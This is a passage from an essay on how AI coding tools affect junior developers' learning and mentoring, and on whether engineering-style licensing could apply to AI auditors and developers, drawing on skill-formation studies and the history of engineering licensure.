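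This arrangement depends on beginners, and software companies have been hiring fewer of them. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers fared much better. AI may not be the only cause, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Students seem to have noticed, as undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse.

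AI companies still have plenty of applicants, so they may not feel a shortage for years. But the senior engineers of the 2040s would normally be starting their careers now. If too few people can start, companies can't create the missing experience later by raising salaries.

### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Beginners who do find jobs may learn less from them. Anthropic published an experiment whose result is unlikely to help it sell its AI coding tools. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a programming library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

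The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

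Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it do everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and they took just two and a half minutes longer on the tasks. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions.

Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The experiment therefore measured how well programmers of any experience level learn something new. Experienced developers at AI companies constantly have to learn new methods, so they could be affected too.

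Programmers now often let an agent edit their code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent, and the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code. The students with the agent built better games in less time, but they understood their own code much less well. When both groups had to add features without the agent, most of that advantage disappeared. Novices with an agent produced games as good as those of more knowledgeable students, so a manager couldn't have told from the games alone who understood the code.

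*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Students who used AI scored 89% on a programming assignment, while those who didn't scored 69%. But in a follow-up quiz, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others.

All three experiments used short tasks, whereas an employee may work with the same code for years and eventually get to know it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that nobody has shown AI to be eroding learning on a large scale, and that the available data mostly record how people use skills they already have. A company can easily see that its programmers finish more work with AI, but it needs to test them without AI to find out whether the beginners are learning.

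If agents write better code than people, forgetting the details of a library could be as harmless as forgetting the old precautions about GPT-2. But people who supervise agents need to notice when something has gone wrong, and that skill suffered most in Anthropic's trial.

### Mentors who became inspectors

AI also makes it harder for mentors to tell what beginners know. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software, with volunteer mentors guiding them. More than 1,000 organisations have taken part since 2005, and some former participants return as mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues read discussions on the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

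Mentors used to judge applicants by their proposals and small pieces of work, but AI can now produce both. One mentor accepted an applicant whose proposal looked right, then discovered that the applicant couldn't use Git, the basic tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an answer written by AI.

Mentors therefore spent more time checking and less time teaching. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't handle the extra work. If mentors leave, the programme also loses the future mentors they would have trained. This differs from the loss Kletz described, because experienced people may leave before anyone can learn from them.

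Some organisations tried to ban AI-written code, but mentors found it nearly impossible to prove who or what had written a piece of code. Others let people use AI as long as they could explain their work. Xing and colleagues prefer the second approach, because a mentor who asks "How did you check it?" is enforcing the rule and also teaching. The question works best in a live conversation, where a contributor can't easily paste it into a chatbot.

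The researchers didn't interview any newcomers, and the mailing list probably attracted mentors with complaints. Several mentors also found AI useful because it gave contributors quick feedback before a person looked at their code. One mentor noticed, though, that it caught syntax errors but missed mistakes that took knowledge of the project to spot.

### A tutor for every newcomer

There is also good evidence that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

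The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for the few who had it write their essays. Most students asked it to explain things, perhaps because the researchers had told everyone that their main task was to learn. Shen and Tamkin had told their programmers to finish as fast as they could, which is more like working in an office with a deadline.

AI tutors can also do well with schoolchildren. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested one with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils tutored by the AI learned at least as much as those who chatted with human tutors. Expert tutors checked every AI message before a pupil saw it, and approved 76.4% of the messages with at most a couple of characters changed. They edited or rewrote the rest, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI would have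 done alone.

An AI company could give every new engineer an AI tutor that could explain every incident in this field as often as needed. An AI reviewer might be more useful, because it could remind people at the right moment. It could prompt a programmer who had just written a login page to consider how the site would store passwords, much as the client's request did in the experiments. But the reviewer would have to identify when a lesson applies, and coding models have done this unreliably with SQL injection.

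Beginners may benefit least from working with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by David Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers who had used it later did better work on their own, but junior lawyers didn't. Perhaps the senior lawyers already knew enough to see what was good about the AI's drafts.

### How a licence works

A course can teach a lesson, but unlike a licence, it can't stop someone who failed it from doing the work. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) distinguishes licensing from two weaker kinds of regulation. Under registration, practitioners only have to put their names and qualifications on an official list. Under certification, an official body tests people's skills, but those without a certificate may still do the work. Under licensing, it is illegal to do the work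 for pay without meeting the government's standards.

American states license engineers under their own laws. According to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM, 2002), the usual model requires an accredited four-year degree, an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, four years of suitable experience, a second exam on professional practice, and recommendations from other licensed engineers. Licensed engineers are personally liable for their work. A state can fine them or take away their licences if they practise beyond their competence.

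Engineers often trace engineering licensing laws to disasters. On 18 March 1937, gas exploded beneath a school in New London, Texas, and killed almost 300 people. According to NOAA (2015), an American government science agency, school officials had approved a connection to a local company's waste-gas line to save money, and nobody could smell the gas collecting in the basement. People believed that poor engineering was partly to blame and demanded that the state register engineers (SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*), and Texas set up its licensing board the same year.

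Texas also became the first state to require gas companies to add a strong smell to natural gas, according to the ASCE Texas Section's *New London School Explosion*. People who have never heard of New London still notice gas leaks because of that smell. The licensing law has been less dependable. According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, legislators exempted employees of private companies in 1965 after industry lobbying, and engineers could get a licence without an exam until 1992.

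Canadian engineers often connect their licensing laws with the Quebec Bridge. The connection is weaker than in Texas, because several provinces passed those laws only in 1920, 13 years after the bridge first collapsed. Since 1925, graduating engineers in Canada have received an iron ring, which they wear on the little finger of their working hand as a reminder of their responsibilities. Wearing it may keep them humble, but it doesn't teach them what to check. A popular story that the first rings were made from the wreckage of the bridge is probably untrue.

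Licensing can also begin without a disaster. Wyoming passed the first American engineering licensing law in 1907 because engineers there objected to unqualified water speculators calling themselves engineers. Professional associations then did much of the lobbying elsewhere. They had a financial interest as well as a concern for safety, since limiting entry to a profession can raise its members' pay.

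### Do licences improve the work?

In 2015 the White House reviewed 12 studies of licensing in fields from dentistry to floristry. Stricter licensing was linked to better quality in only two of them, according to the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank. The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015), which describes the same review, says the benefits are clearest where customers' health or safety is at risk or they can't easily tell good work from bad. Both conditions apply to advanced AI.

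One of the better results concerns midwives in the early twentieth century. The Mackinac Center, another free-market group, quotes a 2016 study by Mark Anderson and colleagues that found that patients were healthier in states that licensed midwives. In some of those states, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a local health worker. Simply teaching people who had no previous training may have helped.

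This research provides little evidence about engineers. Hur and colleagues found small effects on engineers' pay and hours, but didn't study accidents. Comparing licensed engineers with unlicensed ones would be difficult because they do different jobs. About 31% of civil engineers had a licence in 2012, compared with 9% of electrical engineers, and many of the rest worked for companies where they didn't need one. Licensing may well make bridges safer, but codes and independent checks apply to the same bridges, and nobody has separated the effects of the three.

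### Why software escaped

In June 1998 Texas agreed to license software engineers. Supporters of licensing argued that many failures happened because programmers had never heard of well-accepted principles or lacked the discipline to follow them. But the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, called licensing "premature" in May 1999. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee that it thought was moving towards licensing (Communications of the ACM).

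An ACM task force later listed practical objections to licensing software engineers. They would have to pass an exam covering thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which would leave them less time to study computing. Exams took about three years to update, while the field changed much faster, and most states issued licences for life. Experts also hadn't agreed on what an engineer of safety-critical software needed to know. Above all, company employees were exempt in nearly every state, so a licence would have been optional for almost everyone who wrote such software.

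Events in Texas supported the last objection. After four years, two professors at Rice University reported that licensing had had "practically no effect", good or bad (Communications of the ACM's *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*). No student had asked them about it. The professors had opposed licensing from the start, but later events support their account. A national exam for software engineers began in 2013 and attracted 81 candidates in five sittings. In April 2017, it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE (2018), an association of licensed engineers. NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, announced that it would drop the software exam after April 2019.

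The compulsory general exam kept some people away (IEEE-USA InSight), but most software engineers had no reason to take either exam because no employer or law required it. The licence's failure therefore shows that a voluntary licence attracts few people, but we can't infer from it whether a compulsory one would have made software safer.

### Licences for AI work

Most AI licensing proposals cover companies or their models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed something similar that September. Such a licence is more like an airliner's certification than an engineer's licence, because it doesn't require any particular person to have specific knowledge.

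Proposals for individual credentials mostly concern the people who check AI systems. A California bill from 2025 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has offered a voluntary certificate in AI governance since 2024. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters, but there is no standard exam to show whether an auditor could find a serious problem.

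It would be sensible to start licensing with auditors and evaluators, because there are far fewer of them than developers and other people rely on their reports without being able to judge them. The ACM's objection that exams become outdated would still apply, since the answer to a question about the best way to test a model might be wrong within a year. Examiners could concentrate on knowledge that lasts longer, such as how to isolate a dangerous program, how to trace a requirement back to the reason for it, and how managers at NASA and Boeing came to ignore warnings.

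Supervised exams have also become more valuable now that finished work is weaker evidence of its author's skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, between 2018 and 2025. Those with stronger signs of AI use in their practice generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of people linked to two major international contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The paper suggests that AI-free qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to help them practise and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. The finding is only a correlation, but it is a reason to keep some exams free of AI, even for people who will use it every day at work.

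The size of AI teams isn't a serious obstacle to licensing. For a public building, only the engineer who authorises the design needs a licence, however many people worked on it. An AI company could need a licensed person's signature before it began a large training run or a dangerous test. She could certify something narrow, such as that the test environment has no route to the internet, or that she has read a sample of training attempts and found no written reasoning in what the scoring program received. She couldn't honestly certify that the model would always behave well, because nobody yet knows how to establish that.

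A licensed engineer's signature would matter most when a manager wanted to go ahead despite her objections. Thiokol's managers could overrule the engineers who advised against launching Challenger. This would have been harder if the law had required the signature of an engineer who risked losing her licence. The managers might have looked for a more agreeable engineer, but that person would have risked a licence too. This would work in an AI company only if legislators left out the exemption for employees that made software licences pointless.

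AI agents don't fit into this system as practitioners, because an agent can't pay damages and taking away its licence would only switch it off. The person who signs would therefore have to answer for the agents' work as well. One Summer of Code mentor complained that contributors sent in 5,000 lines of code at a time and expected a review within two days. A licensed engineer in that position would need a legal right to refuse, and her company would have to hire more reviewers or let its agents produce less.
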